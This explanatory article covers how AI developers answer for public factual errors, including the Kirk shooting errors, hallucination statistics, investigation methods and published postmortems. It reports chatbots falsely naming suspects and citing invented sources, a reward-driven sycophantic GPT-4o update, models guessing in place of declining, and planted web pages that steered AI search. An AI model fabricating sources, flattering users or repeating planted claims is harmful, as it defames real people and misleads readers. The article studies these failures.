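# Accountability after AI models make factual errors in public

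## Factual errors in public and what it means to answer for them

AI models now answer questions for a large part of the world's population, and some of the answers are false. Most false answers do little harm, but some reach a large audience or wrongly link a real person or firm to a crime or disgrace. People then want to know what the company behind the model will do about it. Accountability for AI errors is the mix of company practice, regulation and case law that deals with the aftermath. It is new and uneven, and it borrows much from older practices, such as newspaper corrections and engineers' reports on system failures.

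The killing of Charlie Kirk, a conservative American activist, provides a fairly complete example. A gunman shot Kirk at Utah Valley University on Wednesday, September 10, 2025, and the public did not learn who the suspect was until Friday morning. Many users of the social network X asked Grok, the site's chatbot, about the killing. CBS News found 10 posts in which Grok identified the wrong person as the suspect, and a dozen instances from the day after the killing in which it described Kirk as alive. Other Grok posts called the FBI's reward offer a hoax. Grok eventually generated a post acknowledging the misidentification, but the wrong person's name and face were already circulating on X.

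A report by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites for reliability, examines one false accusation in detail. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, keeps a copy. Users asked Grok whether a rumour naming Michael Mallinson as the suspect was true. Grok said it was, "based on verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News". None of those outlets had reported it, and giving the rumour false sources was worse than only repeating it.

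Google had a similar problem with its AI Overview, the AI-written summary above its search results. Late on Thursday, a search for Hunter Kozak, the last person to ask Kirk a question, returned a summary that wrongly identified Kozak as the person the FBI was looking for. The false claim no longer appeared by Friday morning. The timing made these errors worse. According to eNCA's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination*, chatbots often give confident answers before anyone has verified the facts, and these answers spread on platforms that had largely scaled back human fact-checking.

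### Terms

A factual error is a false statement of fact produced by a deployed model, meaning one that people outside the company can use. People also call the error a hallucination when the model invented it, as with Grok's nonexistent CNN report. But models also make plenty of factual errors without inventing anything. Many AI products use retrieval, in which the system fetches web pages or documents for the model to base its answer on, and those sources may be wrong.

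The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a 2026 New York Times story, gives an example of Google's AI repeating a false claim. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post about an imaginary hot-dog-eating championship with Germain at the top of the rankings. A day later, Google's summary listed Germain first among tech journalists known for competitive eating. An AI Overview can also contradict a correct source. In response to a question about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, one linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists Ma among the inductees, but stated that there was no record of the induction.

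The developer is the company that builds the model or the AI product and can change how it behaves. A deployer is an organisation that offers someone else's model to its own customers or readers, such as a bank that puts another company's chatbot on its help page. A deployer can switch the chatbot off but usually cannot fix the model. In the Kirk case, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1205* lists xAI (the company behind Grok), Perplexity and Google as both developers and deployers.

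Some organisations that spread an AI model's error are users of the model, not its developers. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists a case in which West Midlands Police in England reportedly relied on false output from Microsoft's Copilot when deciding whether to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv's away fans. The police had their own duty to check the output, but their failure to do so does not seem to excuse the developer's failure.

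An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm. Some definitions add events that nearly did, and the legal definitions differ among themselves. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that separates incidents from "hazards", where the harm is still only possible. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation After Charlie Kirk Assassination* files the Kirk errors as an incident, on the ground that the confusion had already happened. (An AI system writes these classifications, and the OECD warns readers not to treat them as its official view.)

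Notice means telling the developer that a specific output is false. For example, someone gives notice by telling Google that its summary for "Hunter Kozak" accuses an innocent person. A study finding that some percentage of summaries are wrong doesn't count as notice, because it doesn't identify a particular statement to correct. Notice can change a developer's legal position, since a company that leaves a falsehood up after hearing about it will find it harder to claim it didn't know.

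### Four kinds of failure

What a developer should do depends a lot on the kind of failure. Four kinds are worth distinguishing: a one-off false answer, a false claim that recurs across users, an error in the company's own demonstration or automatic feature, and a service outage.

Late in 2025 Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The AI Overview stated that there were "no credible reports" of Hogan's death, directly above a Daily Mail headline about it. This looks like a one-off error. Google's system may generate a new response for each search, so repeating the query seconds later can produce a correct answer. The person who saw the error may then be unable to show it to anyone else, and the developer may be unable to find it.

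A false claim that recurs is easier to find but harder to eliminate. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about false stories, published articles debunking them, and then asked again. On one story, about AI-generated images of Earth, Grok and one of Google's Gemini models used the fact checks and later gave the right answer, while two other Gemini models kept giving the wrong one. Recurrence suggests that the error has a stable source, in the model or in the pages it retrieves, which correcting a single conversation will not fix.

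Another kind of error is one that the company itself puts in front of people. In a product launch, the company picks the question and can check the answer beforehand. An automatic feature such as AI Overview is a milder case. Someone who searches for Hunter Kozak has asked for web pages, but also gets a summary in the most prominent spot. A developer can say, with some justification, that chatbot users chose to consult a chatbot, but that defense is much weaker when the user didn't ask for the summary. The kinds of error can overlap. If an automatic feature shows one false claim to thousands of people, that is also a recurring error and needs the treatment for both.

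Incident databases record both service outages and factual errors, but the two are different problems. Atherton's roundup includes a 13-hour failure of Cost Explorer, an Amazon cloud service, in mainland China, in which the coding agent Kiro reportedly played a part. That failure didn't leave anyone believing something false. Outages are also much easier to notice, because the service stops, alarms go off, customers complain, and the company knows when the trouble began and ended. A false answer sets off no alarm, because the systems that deliver it can't distinguish it from a true one, and often the reader can't either. Practices that work for outages will therefore need some adapting to work for factual errors.

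### Three duties, and to whom developers owe them

Answering for an error comes down to explaining it, repairing it and accepting the consequences.

Explaining an error means saying what happened, why it happened and what the company changed. Engineers call the written account a postmortem. The reason the error happened is its root cause, the condition without which it would not have occurred, or would have been much rarer. Repair, usually called remediation, means stopping the error from recurring and undoing the effects it has already had. Accepting consequences means paying compensation or a fine, or withdrawing a product.

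The main reason for separating these is that a company can do one and skip the others. CBS News collected AI responses about the Kirk shooting, including one in which an X bot from Perplexity, an AI search company, described the shooting as a "hypothetical scenario". Perplexity took the bot down, which stops that bot from making more errors. The company explained only that the bot lacked its latest improvements. A spokesperson added that Perplexity "never claims to be 100% accurate", which reads like an attempt to decline the consequences in advance. Courts have had to decide how far such disclaimers work as a defence.

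Google's false claim about Kozak disappeared overnight. Google said its systems might have "misinterpreted web content or missed some context", which is a guess at a cause, and defended the accuracy of "the vast majority" of its answers. X did not reply. The only admission of the misidentification was Grok's own post, which is hard to give much weight because it is more output from the same model. It doesn't commit anyone at the company to anything or show that anyone there knew of the problem.

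The person whom a false statement describes has the strongest claim to accountability. An AI product could generate false accusations about Mallinson and Kozak whether or not they had used one or agreed to its terms of service. People in their position need the falsehood to stop and those who saw it to learn that it was false. If the damage is serious, they may also need money.

Developers also owe an answer to users who believed the error, and they seem especially prone to forget this. Removing a false summary without notice protects later readers, but people who read it on Thursday night still think Kozak was a wanted man. The public needs the explanation because people keep having to decide how far to trust these systems and have little else to go on. Regulators need facts that a company would rather not publish, such as how many people saw the output and when staff first heard of it.

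These claims can conflict. A frank postmortem helps the public but may also give the injured person's lawyer evidence, so a company that fears a lawsuit has a reason to explain less.

### Why nobody can promise zero errors

No developer can currently promise that its models won't make factual errors. Language models generate probable text, as S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State University told CBS News, and probable text is sometimes false.

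Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests leading models' factual recall in fields such as law, health and business. One of its measures is a "hallucination rate". OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at maximum effort (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate of any model, at 4% (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

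It is very easy to misread the 59% as the share of all answers that are false. The definition is:

hallucination rate = incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, and measures how often it guessed wrong instead of declining or giving a partial answer. Calculating the share of all questions that end in a false answer also requires the model's accuracy. Argon answered about 48% of the questions correctly, so its 4% rate applies to the other 52%, or roughly 2% of all questions. If GPT-6.2 Astra answered, say, two thirds correctly, its 59% rate would apply to the remaining third, or about 20% of all questions.

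That is still a tenfold gap, so developers clearly have some control over how often their models guess. However, Argon was cautious enough that it gave no full answer to about half the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon, a related model, got 58% right, ten points more than Argon, but its hallucination rate was higher at 11%, which means it gave wrong answers to nearly 5% of all questions. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero but would be useless. The test is deliberately hard, and Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so none of these figures is an error rate for everyday use.

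Everyday use, on the other hand, is enormous. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) puts the audience of AI Overviews at more than 2.5 billion people a month. A rough calculation of the false answers they see takes three steps:

- Google handles over five trillion searches a year, by the count on its marketing site Think with Google. That is about 570 million an hour.
- AI Overviews appear on 43% of queries by one firm's data and 48% by another's, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026). The lower figure gives about 245 million summaries an hour.
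- The AI startup Oumi tested AI Overviews for the New York Times. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports that 9% of the 1,609 summaries it could assess were incorrect. Nine percent of 245 million is about 22 million false answers an hour.

The 9% figure is the weakest part of the evidence. Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions compiled by OpenAI. An AI model marked the answers, and people checked a small sample by hand. Google objected that the question set contains mistakes and does not resemble what people search for. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about 3% of their scores on Google's own corrected selection from it. That answers the complaint about mistakes but not the one about resemblance, since the corrected questions come from the same difficult set. Google is probably right that they differ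 from what people search for.

Even if the test overstates the everyday error rate a hundredfold, there would still be around 220,000 false answers an hour, or more than five million a day.

Better models may not reduce the total number of false answers either. Oumi found that 15% of summaries were wrong in October 2025 and 9% in February 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of searches that carry a summary at least doubled, from between 13% and 20% in mid-2025, so the number of false answers quite possibly rose.

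Hardly any of these errors leave a public trace. Between February and April 2026 the AI Incident Database added 109 incidents, a count that includes deepfake scams, stranded delivery robots and everything else people report about AI. No company could investigate five million errors a day one at a time, and a wrong museum date wouldn't warrant an investigation. But some of the five million will be false claims, made to strangers, that a named person is wanted for murder. Since some errors are certain to happen, what must a company do after one?

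## Recording the error and finding its cause

The first step is to save the evidence, because a false answer can disappear before anyone investigates it. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether Nora Velling, an imaginary dentist, is any good. The chatbot searches the web and answers that the state dental board revoked Velling's licence in 2023 for insurance fraud. Velling still has her licence, and nobody has accused her of fraud. The patient cancels an appointment and tells the practice why. Velling, who has never used the chatbot, writes to its developer to demand that the accusation stop.

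If the developer's engineers start looking a week later, they may find a newer model, different instructions and an edited web page. Something similar happened in February 2026, after ChatGPT and Google repeated a hot-dog-eating title that Thomas Germain had invented. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* describes asking Google the question again after Germain's BBC story came out and getting an AI Overview that no longer mentioned him. Anyone who began investigating then would have had to rely on whatever Germain had kept.

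### What to save

To explain the answer about Velling, the developer needs:

- The prompt, with the conversation before it. A patient who asked "Why did Nora Velling lose her licence?" supplied the accusation, and the developer would then have to find out why the model went along with it.
- The full output, including any links. "Lost her licence" and "faced a complaint" are different accusations, and screenshots often cut off the sentence that matters.
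- The time, which ties the answer to one version of the model and one state of the web.
- The model version and its settings, such as temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word.
- The system prompt, meaning the developer's standing instructions to the model. Users don't normally see it, and a developer can change it in minutes.
- The retrieved pages, as copies. A link isn't enough, because the owner of a page can edit it.
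- The number of people who saw the claim. Finding this out means searching the logs for every answer about Velling, including differently worded ones.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) recommends much the same records, plus a dated log of every change to the system and storage that makes tampering detectable. Tampering is a concern because the developer holds evidence that Velling's lawyer may want to use against it.

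### Who notices the error

Developers often learn of errors from people rather than from their own monitoring. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, such as customers and engineers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, and automated monitors caught the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported 13.7%.

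The 38.3% covers all incidents, including outages, so the share for false answers alone is probably much higher. Bad output was the main symptom in only 14.5% of the serious incidents, and Chen and colleagues note that users often spotted it. Part of the gap may exist because the services were immature. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other services. But a monitor that counts failed requests would still miss the answer about Velling.

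Developers therefore rely heavily on complaint channels to detect factual errors. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the public safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and found explicit reporting channels in six. The frameworks of the other five, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, mentioned none. Some of these five may well have channels, since a framework doesn't list everything a company does. But several of the channels that the frameworks do describe are mainly for reporting security flaws, not factual errors.

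*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that OpenAI's feedback form accepts a conversation ID. Engineers can use the ID to go straight to the right log. Velling doesn't have an ID because the conversation belongs to a patient, who may not want to get involved. A channel that works for Velling would have to accept a screenshot, or just the patient's recollection and a rough date, and the developer's staff would have to search for the log.

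That searching can intrude on privacy, because looking up every answer about Velling means opening conversations in which other patients may have mentioned their illnesses or debts. Developers limit the problem by deleting logs. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also had agreements with some business customers to store nothing. Because of these deletions, the record may be gone if Velling hears about the accusation six weeks late.

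Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when an incident needs investigation or the setting is especially risky. Sidhu and colleagues recommend replacing names with pseudonyms, but warn that attackers can sometimes work out the identities anyway. There is no complete solution to this privacy problem, but much of the list above isn't about the user. The developer can keep old system prompts, model versions and change logs for years without keeping any patients' questions, and can preserve the relevant conversations as soon as a complaint arrives.

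### Reproducing the error

The engineers now try to get the chatbot to repeat the claim. They enter the patient's question and get a correct answer about Velling's opening hours. Closing the case there would be a mistake, because answers vary from run to run. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong.

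If the claim appears with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, each run misses it with probability 1 − p, and all n runs miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p = 2%, the chance of seeing the claim at least once is 2% in one run, about 64% in 50 runs and about 95% in 150 runs. So one failed attempt to reproduce the claim shows very little. A 2% rate still matters, because if 500 people look up Velling in a year, about ten of them will read that she is a fraud.

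If the claim doesn't appear in n runs, the engineers can be about 95% confident that its rate is below roughly 3/n. After 150 such runs, they can say that the claim probably appears less than 2% of the time, but not that it never appears.

The runs also have to use the saved system prompt, pages and settings so that they match the original conditions. Setting the temperature to zero to make the test more consistent would hide a claim that appears in one run out of 50, because the model then picks the most likely word at every step and gives nearly the same answer each time.

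Velling shouldn't have to wait for any of this. Engineers at Microsoft often stopped the symptom before fixing the cause. Bugs in the code caused 21.5% of the serious AI incidents that Chen and colleagues studied, but changes to the code resolved only 7.6%. The developer can block the claim in the public product at once and investigate on a private copy. If it has only the public product to test on, the block will also prevent it from studying the error.

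### Testing the possible causes

When engineers can reproduce an error, they can change one thing at a time and see whether the error rate changes. If they delete a suspicious line from the system prompt, they might then see no accusation in 50 runs. By the same formula, this would happen 36% of the time if the line had nothing to do with the error and the rate were still 2%.

The retrieved pages are the easiest place to start. If one of them contains the claim that Velling lost her licence, the engineers can rerun the question without that page, then again with it restored. If the claim disappears and then returns, it came from the page.

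The hot-dog title is unusually easy to trace, because Germain knew that it started with one page on a personal website with little traffic. How readily a product relied on a single source also mattered, since Gizmodo reports that Anthropic's Claude was not fooled, while Google's Gemini and ChatGPT were. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain describes how Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take the title with a rival page and failed. Germain guesses that the BBC story and a few blog posts had given the original claim more weight in search, even though the BBC story said it was false. Velling should probably worry about this, since a news report about the false accusation adds another page linking her name to fraud.

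It isn't clear why the hot dog claim later disappeared. Google and OpenAI may have changed something, since both told Germain they were working on the problem. But by then other web pages had also explained the hoax, and ChatGPT linked to several of them when it dismissed the title as fake. Copies of the retrieved pages from before and after would settle the question. The general weakness was still there, however. Germain had also planted a page about traffic cops who were hula-hooping champions, and when Scientific American's interviewer searched for it during the recording, the AI Overview repeated the claim.

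The pages may also be accurate but about someone else. Perhaps a board in another state revoked the licence of a Nora Vellinger. To test this, the engineers can add Velling's town to the prompt, or take out the pages about Vellinger. They can also ask the model about other dentists, some of whom have a disgraced near-namesake. If the accusations fall mostly on those dentists, the model is mixing people up.

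Rerunning the question with last month's system prompt tests whether a change to the prompt caused the error. Small instructions can matter. Ezell and colleagues cite a line that Anthropic added to Claude's system prompt in September 2024, which told the model never to describe purported events as unverified or as rumours if they came after its training data ended. Anthropic may have wanted to prevent confusing answers about recent news, but a line like that could also stop a model from telling a patient that a fresh rumour about Velling is unverified. xAI has publicly blamed a system prompt change for strange output from Grok.

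A serving fault, meaning a fault in the machines or software that run the model, is less likely here. Chen and colleagues found that faulty processors could produce gibberish, but this error was a fluent accusation with a date. They also describe how a bug could leave an invalid model in service, which would be harder to spot. Engineers can check for a serving fault by running the saved inputs on other machines and looking for a jump in unrelated errors when this one occurred.

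Product design is easy to overlook as a cause because every component may work as intended. For example, the software may shorten long pages before the model receives them, cutting the paragraph in which the board clears the dentist. The product may also be designed to always show an answer, even when the search finds nothing relevant. To test for these causes, the engineers can give the same model the full pages and explicit permission to decline to answer. If the accusation stops, the fault is in the product around the model.

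Training data is harder to test. If the model repeats the claim with retrieval switched off, giving the same year and offence each time, it probably learned the claim from a document in its training data. Details that vary suggest a guess, as with the three different birthdays a model gave for Kalai. Searching the training data for Velling's name can find the document, but proving that it caused the error would require retraining the model without it. That is rarely practical for an error about one person, so the developer can usually identify only a probable cause.

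Sometimes the cause is a training decision that seems unrelated to facts. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite about 3,700 chatbot responses in a friendlier tone while keeping the content the same. They trained five models on these rewrites, then asked the original and warm versions the same questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The warm models' error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher on average, and 11.9 points higher when the question came with an expression of sadness.

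Any extra training might damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a curt, neutral style. These "cold" models did about as well as the originals or better. That makes the warm style the probable cause, although warm and cold responses may differ in other ways too. A developer could easily miss the effect, because scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed except in the smallest model. Commercial training is more elaborate, and the researchers say they don't know how large the effect is in deployed products. Still, a developer that has just made its chatbot friendlier should test the old and new versions on the same questions, including some from upset users who already believe something false.

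### When several causes combine

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same answer. Ezell and colleagues offer a framework for such cases that borrows from how investigators study human error in aviation. They designed it for AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, but most of it also fits a chatbot that searches the web. It sorts causes into system factors (the developer's choices in training and design), contextual factors (the conditions of the particular use), and cognitive errors (the visible failures in how the model handled its task).

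| | Example in Velling's case | Records that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | The software cuts long pages short | System prompt, logs of the software around the model, change logs, training documentation |
| Contextual factors | A page about Vellinger ranks high, and the patient didn't name a town | User's prompt, retrieved pages, records of the search tool |
| Cognitive errors | The model treats two dentists as one | The model's written reasoning and its output |

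Written reasoning can help with all three, but it does not always match the process that produced the answer. Ezell and colleagues also stress that "cognitive error" is a label for behaviour and doesn't imply a human-like mind.

A company could also be tempted to stop investigating at "the model confused two people," because the label sounds like a cause. In this framework, cognitive errors come last in the chain and result from system and contextual factors. The developer can't fix "confusion" directly, but it can stop its software from cutting pages short or have the chatbot check the town before it repeats an accusation.

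This also makes it harder to name a single root cause. The accusation would not have occurred without Vellinger's disciplinary record and might not have occurred without the shortened page, so both qualify. For accountability, it is more useful to name the cause the developer controls.

Outsiders can rarely get this far. Ezell and colleagues tried the framework on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract private data. They couldn't tell from public information whether the model had failed to recognise the hidden instructions as malicious or had recognised them and complied anyway. Even insiders may struggle as systems get more complicated. Sidhu and colleagues, drawing on a 2026 survey of evidence tracing by Wang and colleagues, warn that the memory systems of current AI agents may not record enough for an investigator to follow what happened.

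### Errors without a defect

Suppose none of the tests reveals a cause. No page contains the claim, there is no Nora Vellinger, and nobody has changed anything. Three of 150 runs produce an accusation against Velling, each with a different year and offence. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, give the best-known explanation of errors like this.

Their argument starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Even if every sentence in that text were true, they show, the resulting "base model" would still generate falsehoods. They compare generating statements with a simpler task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. The result is

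err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv is the error rate on the "is it valid?" task. |V| is the number of plausible statements that are valid, and |E| is the number that are false. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it favours and how often those statements really occur.

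The proof uses the model to classify statements, counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. It tests this rule on a set that is half true statements and half random false ones. If the rule accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement enough probability to generate it sometimes. If the rule rejects a true statement, the model has put too little probability on true statements, and since probabilities add up to one, the rest goes mostly to false ones. Both kinds of classification error therefore lead to false output. The factor of two comes from the half-and-half test set, and the subtracted terms cover the exceptions.

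Those terms are often small. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is 1/364. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

When facts follow no pattern, a model can do the validity task reliably only for facts it has seen. It can learn spelling from rules, but it can't work out Velling's birthday from her name. By a statistical result that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of observations that have appeared exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. So if many birthdays appear only once in the training data, many others probably don't appear at all. If 20% of the birthday facts in the data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It is much more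 likely to be wrong about a local dentist's birthday than about Einstein's.

Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the idea in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). That version did not cover prompts or the option of answering "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) adds new lower bounds and notes that one form of the earlier bound becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

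The theory accounts better for the invented details than for the accusation itself. The year and the offence, like a birthday, have many possible wrong answers. But whether Velling has a licence is a yes-or-no question, and for questions with two options Kalai and colleagues prove only a weaker bound, without the factor of two.

More importantly, the bound applies to base models, while the public uses models with further training. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered from a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know". They argue that models keep guessing because of how the field grades them. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so on those tests even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average.

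They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question, awarding 1 point for a correct answer and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one. At t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. If a model is 60% sure, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points for answering and zero for declining, so it should decline.

This argument explains the incentives persuasively, but it is a poor excuse for the errors. Although the tests reward guessing, developers decide how much weight to give them, and the wide gap between Argon's and Astra's hallucination rates suggests that developers have a real choice.

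### What an honest explanation includes

Some errors have a specific defect behind them, such as a planted page, a record of someone with the same name, a bad line in the system prompt, a faulty machine or a shortened page. Engineers can remove the defect and check that the model stops making the claim, and the developer should then name the defect. A false document in the training data is also a defect, but it is usually harder to prove that it caused the error.

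A training decision such as the friendlier tone is an intermediate case, because an experiment can confirm its effect on the error rate but not on a particular answer. If a model got 20% of answers wrong before the change and 27.4% after it, roughly a quarter of the later errors would be due to the change. The developer should report that proportion and admit that nobody can tell whether the error about Velling was one of them.

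When the error is a pure guess about a little-known person, the developer can report only a tendency, but it can still be specific. It could write that it ran the question 1,000 times and got a false accusation in 20 of them, with different details each time; that it found no source for the claim; and that the model tends to guess about people who rarely appear in its training data, because the company had not trained it well enough to decline. The training failure is the most useful part to report because the developer could have prevented it. The statement "AI can make mistakes" omits that cause, and would be equally true if the cause had been a broken system prompt that nobody had checked.

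## Writing the public postmortem

Once the engineers have learned what they can about the cause, the developer has to decide what to publish. Software companies have a format for this, the postmortem, but they developed it for outages and mainly for their own staff.

*Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, calls for "blameless" postmortems. People writing one assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had, and then ask why that information was wrong or incomplete. Google recommends this because engineers who expect punishment tend to hide problems. It traces the idea to healthcare and avionics, where mistakes can be fatal.

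Aviation also relies on outsiders. The National Transportation Safety Board, a US government agency, investigates accidents and writes its own reports, so the public doesn't depend on an airline's account of its own crash. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can report mistakes and near misses confidentially to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected over two million reports since 1976. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports.

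The blameless approach suits language models fairly well. If software cut short the page that cleared Nora Velling, the imaginary dentist, it hardly matters which engineer set the length limit compared with the fact that nobody tested it on pages about disciplinary cases. But engineers write blameless postmortems for colleagues, and Velling isn't one. The company can reasonably forgive the engineer, but it still chose to release a product that makes claims about people, and it shouldn't write as if nobody were responsible for the error.

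Other parts of the practice fit factual errors less well. Engineers can see when an outage ends, but a false claim that appears in 2% of answers can seem to be gone when it isn't. AI developers also investigate themselves, and usually no outsider inspects the logs before the developer publishes the postmortem.

### What to include

Suppose the page-shortening software did cause the accusation against Velling. The developer's postmortem should include:

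- The false claim and the correct facts. Readers who believed the claim won't realise that a notice about "inaccurate information on a healthcare provider" applies to them. Velling may not want another web page that links her name to fraud, so the developer should ask her first. If she objects, it can leave her name out and write directly to the users who saw the claim.
- How many people saw it, for how long, and how the developer counted them. Velling needs this to judge the damage, and "a small number of users" could mean six or sixty thousand.
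- How the error came to light, with the dates of the first complaint and the first response. If a month passed between them, the complaint channel needs fixing too.
- The cause, and how confident the engineers are in it. "The claim disappeared in 300 runs once we stopped shortening pages" is much stronger than "the model may have lacked context".
- Why testing missed it. The same gap is probably letting other errors through, since other dentists have disgraced near-namesakes too.
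- The correction, with its date and the products it covers. A filter that blocks one sentence about Velling does nothing for anyone else.
- The evidence that the correction works, such as error rates on the same questions before and after. Otherwise readers have only the company's word.
- What the developer doesn't know. If it deletes logs after 30 days, for example, its count of readers may be far too low.
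- A date for a follow-up. Nobody can ever show that a company broke an undated promise to "improve testing".

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a detailed account of bad model output. Both cover most of this list, though neither is about a particular false claim.

### OpenAI's account of a sycophantic model

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a pattern in which a model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval. This can easily lead to factual errors, because such a model tends to confirm what the user already believes.

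OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24 and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29 and a much longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2. In a blog post with the same title as the second explanation, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) said he had found the first "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good outage postmortem.

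In its longer account, OpenAI describes training its updates with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed one change at a time.

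OpenAI was franker about its testing. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, which it admitted "was the wrong call". This is probably the most useful admission in the document, because it concerns a decision that managers could have made differently.

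OpenAI also admitted that it used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to block launches. A model could therefore do badly on them and still be released.

OpenAI didn't report how much more often the new version flattered people or agreed with them, or how many people used it. The first post mentions 500 million weekly users, but that figure covers everyone who used ChatGPT.

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests look good. It also promised to improve its tests, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, offer an optional early trial of some updates, and describe the known limitations of even small updates.

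There is some evidence of progress on sycophancy. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI described GPT-5, released that August, as a significant improvement on GPT-4o in this respect, though this is the company's own assessment. The promise about hallucination is harder to check because OpenAI's post set no threshold for blocking a launch. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the high hallucination rate of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, breaks that promise.

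### Anthropic's account of three serving faults

Anthropic's problem in August and September 2025 came from the machines and software that run its Claude models. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), users' complaints at first looked like normal variation in quality. On September 9, five weeks after the earliest fault began, Anthropic described two faults on its status page in *Model output quality* (2025). Three days later it promised a technical postmortem for the following week, and it published *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) on September 17.

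One fault sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on August 5 and at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the fault much worse, and it peaked at 16% of requests on August 31. Follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server, so some users could get several poor answers in a row. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. A company that published only the 0.8% figure would be accurate but very misleading about how many people the fault affected.

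Another fault, introduced on August 25, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic undid the change responsible on September 2.

The remaining fault was in the step that chooses each word. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable next words. This method sometimes dropped the most probable word because of a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. In principle, that could turn a true answer into a fluent false one, for example if the dropped word was "active" and the next candidate for Velling's licence was "revoked". An earlier workaround had hidden the bug, but engineers removed the workaround in August, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. Engineers never reproduced the bug in Sonnet 4, but undid the change there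 as a precaution. Anthropic then switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

Anthropic admitted that its tests hadn't detected what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules kept engineers from reading many of the conversations they needed. It also had no good way to connect complaints with recent changes, so when complaints rose on August 29, staff didn't immediately suspect the traffic change. The company promised more sensitive tests, continuous testing on the systems that serve the public, and better tools for investigating complaints.

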